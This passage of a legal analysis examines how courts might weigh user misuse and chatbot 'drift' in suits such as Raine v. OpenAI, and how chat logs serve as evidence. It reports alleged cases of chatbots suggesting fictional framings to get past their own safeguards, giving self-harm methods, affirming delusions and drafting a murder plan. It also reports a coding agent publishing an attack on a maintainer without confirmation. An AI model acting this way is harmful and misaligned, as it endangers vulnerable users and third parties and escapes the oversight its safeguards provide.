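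CACI 433 gives defendants some extra protection when the later act was intentional or criminal. A defendant escapes liability if it proves that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation it created to commit "this type of act". In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), an appeal court held that this test did not belong in a design-defect case about a truck's windshield, because the person who threw a lump of concrete at the truck had not done so to exploit a weakness in the glass. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot does exploit a weakness, so a developer could argue that *Collins* does not apply and ask for the more protective test.

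Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has made a related argument in asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument will count for less if the court asks only whether OpenAI could have foreseen that general kind of harm. The no-duty argument could still end the case, because a negligence claim requires a duty.

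### Hilbert's layers of intention

Hilbert's October 2026 article in PNAS tries to give these doctrines a common basis. Hilbert argues that every AI output combines human intentions from five layers. Developers and their investors choose what the system is trained to achieve (layer 0), and developers choose the data and training methods (layer 1). A deployer chooses the audience, instructions and guardrails (layer 2). The user writes the prompts (layer 3). Users and operators then have a continuing duty to notice and correct harm (layer 4).

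Responsibility at each layer depends on how specifically a party intended the output and how foreseeable the harm was. Hilbert compares a chatbot to a die. The maker of a die with only one face knows what it will show, whereas the maker of an ordinary die chooses the odds but not the result. A developer shapes the odds of a dangerous answer without choosing its words, so its responsibility depends on whether it set acceptable odds and disclosed the known dangers.

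For circumvention, Hilbert asks whether the user's instructions dominated the output and whether the user got around "reasonable safeguards". If so, responsibility can shift towards the user, but the company remains liable if its safeguards were inadequate. This largely agrees with California law. Under the same approach, the developer would bear more responsibility for drift, because Ruth never asked for the instructions her chatbot offered.

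A tester intends a dangerous output just as specifically as a poisoner does, so Hilbert's grading by specificity would rank them equally unless a court also considered what each meant to do with the answer.

Hilbert also does not define a reasonable safeguard, but offers some evidence about what is feasible. On a child-safety benchmark's test for emotional grooming and manipulation, scores ranged from 0% for xAI's Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that low scores reflect commercial choices. The scores at least suggest that safer designs were possible by late 2025. However, the test does not measure resistance to tricks, and an earlier model's developer may not have known how to achieve the later score.

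The article is advocacy as well as analysis. Hilbert has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and thanks a prominent plaintiffs' lawyer for inspiration.

### Is everything foreseeable?

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how specifically a court describes it. Before the first chatbot went on sale, developers could foresee that someone would use one to hurt somebody, but not that a man who once spent a summer with a heating contractor would poison his upstairs neighbour. If courts can choose either description, foreseeability may only be a label for a decision they have made for other reasons.

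Case law somewhat limits the choice of how to describe the risk. In *Kane v. Hartford* (1979), a California court looked for "a particular and foreseeable hazard" to a foreseeable class of people, which is narrower than harm in general. *Ewart v. Southern California Gas* (1965) adds that a superseding cause is one outside the risk the defendant created. The right description is therefore the one that explains why the safeguard was needed. The risk of carbon monoxide poisoning was the reason to refuse Howard bypass instructions. If he had dropped a wrench on Joan's foot on his way to the furnace, the chatbot's answer would have contributed to her injury, but that injury would be unrelated to the reason for withholding the instructions.

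Amazon raised a harder version of the objection in *Scott*, arguing that no principle determines how much misuse a seller must hear about before it has to stop selling. The court did not set a number. The risk-benefit test partly answers the objection, since a company should need fewer reports to act on a danger of death than on one of embarrassment. But foreseeability usually goes to a jury, so a developer with good safeguards may have to pay for years of litigation before it is cleared. Jurors who know how badly a conversation ended may also overestimate how predictable the ending was.

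Rane worries that a developer that expects knowledge to create liability has a reason not to look for problems, since what it can foresee depends largely on its own testing. The legal standard also covers what the developer should have known, but a claimant then has to prove what proper testing would have revealed. This is easier for common jailbreaks, which users discuss openly, than for gradual drift, which may be visible only to someone who reads weeks of private conversation. OpenAI's August 2025 statement about long exchanges makes proof easier in drift cases.

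## What have the lawsuits over ChatGPT shown about blaming the user?

By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether a user's misuse of ChatGPT excuses OpenAI or reduces what it owes. The lawsuits have mostly shown how differently two sides can read the same conversation log. *Raine v. OpenAI* is the clearest example, because both the family and the company have given their readings in court papers.

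Adam Raine, a high school student in California, was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The fullest account of his conversations with ChatGPT is the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025. It gives the family's side, and no court has tested its allegations.

### From homework to confidant

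In September 2024 Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry, Spanish grammar, universities, California's driving rules and how to become a doctor. Late that autumn he wrote that he felt lonely and anxious and had no happiness. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to explore his feelings with him. In December he wrote that it was calming to know he could end his life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT replied that he was not alone and that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".

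The family alleges that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered his questions about ways to die, sometimes mentioning crisis resources first. By 10 March he had told ChatGPT that he often fantasised about suicide and had made preparations. He survived several attempts over the next few weeks and told the chatbot about them. He also wrote that he wanted to leave evidence in his room so that somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to, and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". In his last days it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

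The family also alleges that OpenAI's own software detected the danger as it developed, flagging 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". But the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm risk. The family says that ChatGPT refused to draw him a picture of a celebrity, but that OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation with him.

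Some of the family's numbers are hard to reconcile. *News Alert* (2025), the family's summary of the amended complaint, reports 300 chats a day in April, 17% of them containing self-harm language. If a "chat" means a message, that is about 50 a day, far more than the 20 or so flagged each week. Either the software missed most of these messages or the two counts define self-harm language differently. Which explanation is right affects how much warning OpenAI had.

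### "Building a character"

The exchange most helpful to OpenAI took place around 21 March. Adam asked about suicide methods, and ChatGPT answered. It then said that if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", it could help make the details realistic, and that if his reasons were personal, it was there for that too. When he asked something more specific, the chatbot resisted and gave him crisis resources. He replied that he was building a character, and it thanked him for clarifying and answered. Early on 22 March he came back and described an attempt that, according to the family, had followed the chatbot's instructions.

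The family says ChatGPT taught Adam how to get past its safeguards. OpenAI later called the same conduct circumvention. If Adam knew that his reason was false and gave it to get an answer, he circumvented a safeguard, whoever thought of the idea. But one can infer less from the lie because the chatbot suggested it. Adam only had to pick one of two explanations the chatbot had just offered, whereas Colin, who posed as a police trainer, had to work out for himself what kind of story might succeed.

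The safeguard may also have been built to accept such explanations. According to the family, OpenAI instructed the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. A model following those instructions would accept an innocent reason even from someone who had spent months telling it he wanted to die.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and argued that his own misuse had caused or contributed to any harm. It said he had broken its terms of use, which forbid bypassing safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used it.

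In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint contained only "selective portions" of the chats. The company had given the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. By mid-December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. He added that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

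| What the log contains | Read as drift (the family) | Read as misuse (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Months of schoolwork, then confidences | ChatGPT drew him into relying on it before he raised suicide | His risk factors were older than his use of ChatGPT |
| His statement that he was building a character | ChatGPT had suggested the explanation and already had his history | He bypassed a safeguard, which the terms forbid |
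| Repeated referrals to help | ChatGPT mentioned help, then went on with the subject | ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times |
| Open talk of suicide in his last weeks | ChatGPT recognised the danger and kept going | The quoted excerpts leave out necessary context |

Adam's earlier risk factors support a serious argument about causation. The complaint itself quotes him as saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so a jury could conclude that he might have died anyway. But the risk factors are not evidence of misconduct, because being ill is not a fault. Courts also generally hold a careless defendant responsible for injuring someone unusually vulnerable, even if a sturdier person would have been unhurt. And since Adam told the chatbot about his history, the family can use the same statement to argue that ChatGPT should have been more careful with him.

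The 100 referrals show that a safeguard was operating some of the time. But if the software flagged 377 messages, as many as 270 or so drew no referral, even if each referral answered a different flagged message. The two totals come from opposing sides and may not be comparable. A referral also does little good if the next paragraph contains the information it was meant to replace, which the family alleges happened repeatedly.

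Circumvention explains less of the chat log than OpenAI's defence requires. Adam gave no cover story in the last conversation, as the family quotes it, and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." OpenAI could still argue that what he had learned under a pretence in March contributed to his death in April. But ChatGPT had allegedly been answering similar questions since January without him using any pretence, so the lie may not have made much difference. The missing context matters most here, because the full transcripts could contain many more cover stories than the family's lawyers chose to quote.

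On the published evidence, Adam's log contains a long drift and at least one act of circumvention. Moore and colleagues found the same mixture in one of their participants' logs. Jurors would still have to assign Adam a single percentage of fault, and they would measure him against a reasonably careful 16-year-old, not an adult. OpenAI could hardly claim it did not know he was a child if its software had stored his age. In California, his percentage would reduce his parents' award, and only extreme misuse would end their claim.

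### Did OpenAI remove the safeguard on purpose?

The original complaint accused OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market without adequate testing. The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards. *News Alert* describes this change as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct".

The allegation depends on three versions of the rules OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT's behaviour. From 2022, OpenAI's rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. On 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI told it to give users who made such requests a space to feel "heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm. On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told ChatGPT to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use then grew from a few dozen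 chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%.

That timing fits the family's theory but does not prove it. Adam's distress was deepening anyway, and a suicidal person is likely to write more about suicide as the danger grows. The May 2024 change also has an innocent explanation, since a flat "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to a frightened teenager, and a company might well want its chatbot to continue the conversation. Supplying dangerous information during that conversation is harder to defend, and the May 2024 rules appear to forbid it.

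"Intentional misconduct" also conflates two questions that people confuse when they judge users: whether someone meant to do the act, and whether they meant to cause the harm. OpenAI certainly meant to change its rules, but the complaint doesn't really allege that it meant anyone to be hurt. It alleges that executives knew that features designed to create emotional attachment would endanger minors, and released GPT-4o anyway. Under the *Model Penal Code*, that is recklessness, unless they were practically certain that someone would be harmed. Altman later estimated that 1,500 people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking their own lives, but he said so after the Raines sued, so the estimate is weak evidence of what he knew in 2024.

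The family may not need to prove intent. The amended complaint makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, unfair business practices and Adam's death, and none requires proof that OpenAI wanted to hurt him. California also allows punitive damages for despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The charge of intent would probably matter most when jurors divide the fault, because a company's deliberate decision looks worse than an oversight when weighed against a teenager's lie.

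A less dramatic allegation may better support the family's case that Adam drifted. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-4o on a test of refusing self-harm instructions, which apparently used single prompts. When the company later tested the same model on conversations with several turns, it scored 73.5%. The second test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop. But the drop suggests that the weakness could be measured without waiting for a user to be harmed, and this evidence does not depend on what Adam intended.

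### One user, two victims

Other suits vary the facts in useful ways:

| Case | Who was harmed or threatened | Main difference from *Raine* | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams estate | The user's mother | The victim never used the chatbot | Joined to the coordinated California cases |
| Soelberg estate | The user | He had also killed someone | A federal judge refused to pause it |
| Anonymous woman | The user's former girlfriend | She says she warned OpenAI | A judge kept the user's account blocked |
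| Gates | The user's husband | The user allegedly came to want a killing | Filed in autumn 2026 |

The first two suits arise from the same conversations. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, according to police quoted by Fortune (2025). Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. His own estate filed a federal suit later the same month. The estate's lawyers, Hagens Berman, allege that he spent hundreds of hours with a chatbot that repeatedly affirmed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that the chatbot validated his belief that his mother was spying on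 him and convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

Both estates therefore describe gradual drift, and the reported allegations are mainly that ChatGPT affirmed the user, not that the user tricked it. But a delusion could explain why someone intended to kill without showing that they lacked that intent, as with Chail, who set out to assassinate the Queen.

Soelberg's fault matters differently in each suit. Adams did nothing wrong, so in her estate's suit, blaming Soelberg, her son, would affect only how much of the loss OpenAI and Microsoft must cover. If California law applies, her estate could generally collect all of any economic loss from one liable defendant. For other losses, such as companionship, each party at fault owes only its own share, so her estate would not recover Soelberg's share unless his estate could pay it.

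In the suit brought by Soelberg's estate, any fault that jurors assign to him directly reduces the award. OpenAI could also point out that courts are reluctant to let people who intended harm sue someone who was merely careless. The estate's obvious reply is that it is suing over his suicide, not the murder.

OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss that case or pause it until the state case was over. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 and accused the company of "repeatedly" misstating the law, according to Courthouse News. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that he found "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would settle everything in the federal case, since one centres on the mother's killing and the other on the son's suicide. His ruling decided only which court should hear the dispute, but it means two juries could one day assess the same man's conduct and assign him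 different percentages of fault.

### A warning from outside the chat

In *Raine*, the alleged warnings came from software, and OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company had read them. A suit filed in April 2026 involves a warning from a person. The anonymous plaintiff says she told OpenAI about her former boyfriend, a ChatGPT user who had recently left a mental health facility. She expected him to go back to the chatbot to plan threats and violence.

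The two sides disagree about when OpenAI first learned of the situation. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the company says that it suspended the account on 8 April, when it found out, and that she sued the next day. Edelson, who represents her too, says OpenAI had refused to act for months. Judge Kahn in San Francisco ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs.

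According to Edelson, the judge made that order within one business day. It was not a ruling on fault. If the woman's account is right, though, the user's intent would be a much weaker defence for OpenAI. The company could not easily argue that it had no reason to expect wrongdoing by a man whose likely victim had named him, whether he was tricking the chatbot or had come to believe something false with its help. The date of the first warning may therefore matter more than his messages to the chatbot.

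### From a delusion to a plan

In the North Carolina case, the user's state of mind allegedly changed during the conversations. James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, is suing OpenAI and Altman on nine grounds, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026). Press reports date the suit to early November 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix list it among those filed in San Francisco on 14 October.

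Gates alleges that ChatGPT acted as an "echo chamber" while his marriage broke down. According to Law360's summary of the complaint, his wife came to believe that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced. ChatGPT allegedly drew up a plan for her to murder him and get away with it. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* identifies the model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

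If these allegations are true, she drifted into the belief but acted deliberately. If she asked for help avoiding detection, she probably knew her plan was a crime, which would make an insanity defence harder.

The published reports don't show whether she asked for the plan or ChatGPT volunteered it, or whether it ever refused her. From those facts we could tell whether she simply asked, worked around a refusal, or was more like Ruth. As in Ruth's case, they would probably matter more to how jurors divide the fault than to whether the product was defective.

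### Where the cases stand

Most of the California suits are now part of one proceeding, JCCP 5431. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) created it on 3 February by bringing together 12 cases, including those of the Raine family and the Adams estate. OpenAI supported this, and both of those plaintiffs opposed it. The order paused the cases and any further challenges to the pleadings until a new judge took over. By August Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs.

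In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation, announced three more suits that it expects to join the proceeding, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer, which is also an allegation of drift. KQED's report, published on 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

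Coordination may postpone the question of user fault. The lawyers who requested it told the court they expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in all eight original cases. A court could decide for all the cases whether GPT-4o's safeguards weakened in long conversations, but misuse is harder to decide jointly because whether a particular user lied to get an answer depends on that user's log. Users also differ in how much care a jury can expect of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases involve deaths, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48.

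State attorneys general have sued OpenAI on grounds that make user fault largely irrelevant. Eight of them sued on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts, and Florida had sued in June. As Bernard and Hendrix explain, the main accusation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. If that is true, a parent who relied on the claim was misled whether or not the child later tricked the chatbot. The states also cite the ease of circumventing some guardrails as evidence that OpenAI's promises were false, whereas OpenAI relies on circumvention as a defense in *Raine*. These cases are at an early stage, and none appears to have produced a ruling on the point.

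Courts may also decide some suits without considering what the user intended. In the Florida State University shooting case, OpenAI raises a free-speech defence as well as its argument about duty. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has asked the court to reject the free-speech defence. If either argument succeeds, the gunman's state of mind won't affect that part of the case.

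*Raine* could also settle. A law firm's article on Mondaq, first published in January 2026, notes that *Garcia v. Character Technologies* settled before the court ruled on the merits of the design and warning claims. At that time, the court in *Raine* had not decided duty, defect or causation either, and jurors would normally consider Adam's share of the fault only if his parents proved all three.

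## What can a conversation log prove about what a user intended?

If *Raine* reaches a jury, both sides will ask jurors to infer from a log what Adam intended. According to Just Security, prosecutors can prove a state of mind with direct or circumstantial evidence, and a log can contain both. If Colin had typed "I want to know where she goes at night", that would be direct evidence of his aim. If his log contained only a refusal, a new chat and a story about police training, jurors would have to infer his aim from his behaviour.

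### The signs and their innocent explanations

Most signs bear mainly on one kind of intent, either towards the safeguard or towards the harm.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a harmful aim | Anger, a joke, fiction or illness | The harm |
| The user rewords a request after a refusal | The chatbot misread a harmless request | The safeguard |
| The user gives false context, such as an invented job | Embarrassment, privacy or curiosity about the system's limits | The safeguard |
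| The user splits a task into harmless-looking parts | People do most large tasks in steps | The safeguard, especially if the split follows a refusal |
| The user is the first to propose an evasive frame, such as a story | The user really is writing a story | The safeguard |
| The user carries on after a specific warning | The user didn't believe it, or the chatbot later contradicted it | The harm, since it suggests awareness of a risk |
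| The user asks shortly before the harmful act | Coincidence, or fear that someone else will do it | The harm |
| The user acts outside the chat, for example by buying equipment | The purchase has a lawful use | The harm |

Even a vivid message can be hard to interpret. Prosecutors in Los Angeles used Jonathan Rinderknecht's ChatGPT history when they tried him for starting the blaze that became the deadly Palisades Fire. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026), jurors heard that he had repeatedly asked for images of a city in flames months before the fire, and had cursed at the chatbot when it called the scene too violent. His anger shows that he wanted the picture, but it is much weaker evidence that he wanted a fire. TechSpot (2026) reports that he also asked whether he could be responsible for a fire that his fallen cigarette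 had caused, which either a frightened smoker or an arsonist preparing an excuse might ask.

The first jury split 10 to 2 in Rinderknecht's favour. A second jury convicted him of arson in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson*, 2026). Neither result shows how much weight jurors gave the chats.

In *Raine*, the chatbot was the first to mention a fictional purpose. Something similar may have happened before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a magazine article that reported ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article did not describe its sources. If the article is right, she knew the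 fictional frame was a way around the safeguards, so using it was circumvention. But as with Adam's cover story, jurors could infer less about her intent from this frame than from one she had invented herself.

The chatbot's suggestion is also evidence about the developer. When American prosecutors pursued Backpage, a classified-advertising site, they relied partly on evidence that employees had coached advertisers to reword prostitution ads to pass the site's moderation. Just Security explains that such detailed help made it easier to infer the company's purpose. No OpenAI employee is known to have chosen to coach the Tumbler Ridge user, so the chatbot's advice would be weak evidence of the company's intent, though good evidence of a faulty safeguard.

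Timing can change what a message proves. Above the Law (2025) describes a chat on the phone of a man police suspected of smashing cars in a university parking lot. The chat began about ten minutes after the vandalism allegedly ended, and the user asked whether he could go to jail. The chat helps identify the culprit but is weaker evidence of what he intended beforehand. KRDO reports that prosecutors in a Florida murder case quote a suspect's question about what happens to a person in a dumpster. Such a question suggests planning if asked before a death and concealment if asked afterwards, though a crime writer might ask it at any time.

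Acts outside the chat are often the best evidence of whether a user intended harm, because someone who is only curious has little reason to do them. Without them, a tester's log can look exactly like an attacker's. For example, a journalist for Mother Jones (2026) pushed past ChatGPT's initial resistance while pretending to plan a mass shooting.

### Combining two signs

Jurors rarely put numbers on an inference like this, but a worked example shows how much a sign can add. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a juror starts by thinking that one in ten users in a given situation is an attacker, who means the harm as well as the trick. The odds of attack are then 1 to 9. To take account of a sign, the juror multiplies the odds by how many times likelier the sign is from an attacker than from anyone else:

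odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

| What the juror knows | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the log yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The user reworded after a refusal | 4 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| There is also a second, independent sign | 5 | 20 to 9 | 69% |
| The second sign overlaps with the first instead | 1.5 | 6 to 9 | 40% |

Rewording alone would not meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but two independent signs would, with a probability of 69%. That might not satisfy the clear and convincing evidence standard that California sets for punitive damages, and it falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law gives reasonable doubt no percentage, but if a juror wanted 95%, the two signs together would have to be 171 times as likely in an attacker's log as in another user's, and here they are only 20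 times as likely.

The last row shows why independence matters. Two signs are independent here if, among attackers and separately among everyone else, people who show one are no more likely than others to show the second. Rewording and false context probably don't meet that condition, since many people reword a request by adding a reason. A false story therefore adds less evidence once the juror knows that the user reworded the request. If it is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else, the probability that the user is an attacker stays below half.

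The California Supreme Court dealt with this mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). A prosecutor had multiplied the supposed frequencies of a couple's features, including the man's beard and moustache, and argued that only one couple in 12 million would match. The court overturned the conviction, partly because many men with beards also have moustaches, so the prosecutor should not have multiplied those frequencies as if they were independent.

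The likelihood ratio of four may also be too high. It is possible only if no more than a quarter of non-attackers reword after a given refusal. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 68% of the people who had met a refusal and answered the follow-up question had tried to get the answer anyway. If non-attackers reworded at that rate, the ratio could not exceed about 1.5, and rewording would raise the probability of attack from 10% to no more than about 14%. But the 68% includes anyone who had ever tried, so the rate for any single refusal is presumably lower.

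The starting odds are just as uncertain. A log that reaches court after a killing comes from an unusual group of users, so a juror might reasonably start above one in ten, whereas a company scanning millions of ordinary conversations would start much lower.

### What the log leaves out

A transcript can be accurate and still omit things that would change how a juror reads it:

- **Deleted and temporary chats.** The missing part could contain an innocent explanation or an open statement of a harmful aim. People delete chats for privacy as well as to hide evidence.
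- **Other accounts.** OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but she opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Either account's log would be incomplete without the other.
- **Memory.** A reply that seems to come from nowhere may rest on a stored note about something the user wrote months before.
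- **Hidden instructions.** Users don't see all the instructions that developers and deployers give a model, such as the one to assume good intentions that the Raine family alleges.
- **Model version and settings.** A model can answer the same message differently on two occasions, and the company may have retired the version the user had. An expert who reruns the conversation therefore can't prove how the original model would have responded to a different message.
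- **Safety flags and staff decisions.** Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge user's messages and that staff debated whether to call the police. Such records are better evidence of what the company knew than of what she intended.
- **The user's condition.** A transcript may give no hint that someone was drunk, psychotic or had not slept for two nights.

The omissions can make a user look more or less at fault. If Ruth's export left out the chatbot's stored notes, she might appear to have raised her suspicions more abruptly than she did. If Colin's export left out a deleted chat in which he threatened his former girlfriend, he might look like a tester.

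### Will a court admit it?

A party that wants jurors to read a log must first authenticate it. In federal court this means producing enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the log is what the party claims. Anyone can fake or crop a screenshot. An export from the company's servers is harder to dispute, especially with a certificate from someone who knows how the system keeps its records. But an export proves only which account sent a message. A relative may have typed it, so lawyers also look at where the device was and whether the messages contain details only one person would know.

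The hearsay rule generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true, but it excludes less of a chat log than one might expect. A prosecutor can use Colin's messages against him, because federal rules don't treat a party's own statements as hearsay when the opposing side offers them. The rule also has an exception for statements about the speaker's current state of mind. Under this exception, "I'm going to put it on his phone" could be evidence of Ruth's plan, but "He lied to me on Friday" could not prove that her husband lied.

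In a case like *Raine*, the family can offer the user's messages to show what warnings the company's systems received, whether or not the messages were true. California also has a hearsay exception that lets the defendant in a wrongful-death suit use the dead person's statements against the family. The hearsay rule probably doesn't cover the chatbot's replies, because it applies to statements by people and because a party may be offering the replies only to show what the user read.

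A judge can still exclude evidence that would unfairly inflame jurors. At the first Palisades trial, the judge barred the AI images but allowed the prompts, News Times (2026) reports. That division makes sense if the issue is intent, because Rinderknecht wrote the prompts but did not choose every detail of the pictures. If one side quotes only part of a log, the other can ask the court to admit any other parts that jurors should, in fairness, consider with it.

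### Privilege and control of the log

A user's conversations with a chatbot have little legal protection. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' messages. The judge found it harder to decide whether Heppner had sought legal advice, since he meant to talk to his lawyers afterwards. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned as their agent.

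Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects some material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this argument too, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written nor requested the reports. Other courts have been more generous to people who represent themselves. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes a Michigan ruling that using AI did not waive the protection, since AI platforms are "tools, not persons". A Colorado court reached a similar conclusion in *Morgan v. V2X* in March 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. These rulings would rarely protect the chats that matter most to user fault. Ruth, for example, wrote hers before anyone was hurt, when she had no lawsuit in view.

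Police can often read chats without requesting them from the developer. In a *Washington Post* investigation quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026), a defence lawyer said most people consent when officers ask to look through their phones. The newspaper found chatbot logs in 12 court cases over two years, though police and litigants don't present everything they collect. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to government agencies in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier.

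A victim or a bereaved family may depend on the company for the chat logs. Suzanne Adams's estate alleged in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the company had refused to provide her son's full chat history. Much of what the public knew came from videos he had posted of his own screen, so he had chosen which parts people saw. In *Raine*, OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selectively from the chats.

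In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI wanted the shooter's logs kept secret, citing Canadian privacy law, a police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December 2026, Judge Corley ordered that most of the logs be released on 8 December. She noted that neither the police nor the provincial government had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The release will exclude the conversations about weapons and explosives while the parties propose how to file them under seal. The public should therefore be able to check much of what journalists have reported, but may not see some of the passages most relevant to how the safeguards failed.

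In a separate privacy suit, OpenAI has argued that users agreed that their prompts might be disclosed to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The two positions don't strictly conflict, since users can agree to some disclosure without agreeing to publication. But a company that can make both arguments has considerable influence over who sees a log and when.

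Companies must preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company carelessly loses a log, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side's case. The judge can also tell jurors to presume the log was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it.

### Can a court avoid asking what the user intended?

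In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) considers a user's private intent too hard to prove from loosely worded instructions, and a model's internal workings no easier to prove. Yao would have courts look for the point at which an interaction departed from the undertaking the user had authorised. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understands intentions as parts of plans that people keep to and coordinate with others. Yao claims only that users often act as if an AI system shared a plan with them, not that it does.

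The proposal is mainly for AI agents. A court would classify the particular harmful step by asking four questions of the log:

1. Did the user give the system an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the system take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one, without asking for confirmation?

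The answers help sort the step into one of three types, the second of which has two forms:

| Type of interaction | Yao's example | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the user controls each step | A calculator or text editor | Ordinary product law applies |
| Joint planning: the system chooses how to reach the user's goal | An agent asked to arrange meetings at Davos agrees to a $31,000 sponsorship | Generally not the user, unless they controlled or knowingly approved the means; the developer or deployer may be |
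| Joint planning: the user follows the system's advice | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Depends on whether the system disclosed its uncertainty and whether the user checked |
| Autonomous drift: the system substitutes a new goal | A companion chatbot begins to encourage self-harm unprompted | The developer, under strict liability; the user's liability ends |

Each rule has a precedent in how the law treats people who work together. A client who orders only a result is usually not liable for an independent contractor's methods. A professional who takes a consultant's advice has to question it if it looks wrong. An employer is not liable for an employee who abandons the job on a "frolic" of their own. Yao treats a drifting AI system in much the same way, except that its developer has to pay.

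One incident can include several types. Yao describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had told it to fix bugs and write blog posts, which was joint planning. Writing the attack was closer to autonomous drift, and publishing it without confirmation raised a separate design question.

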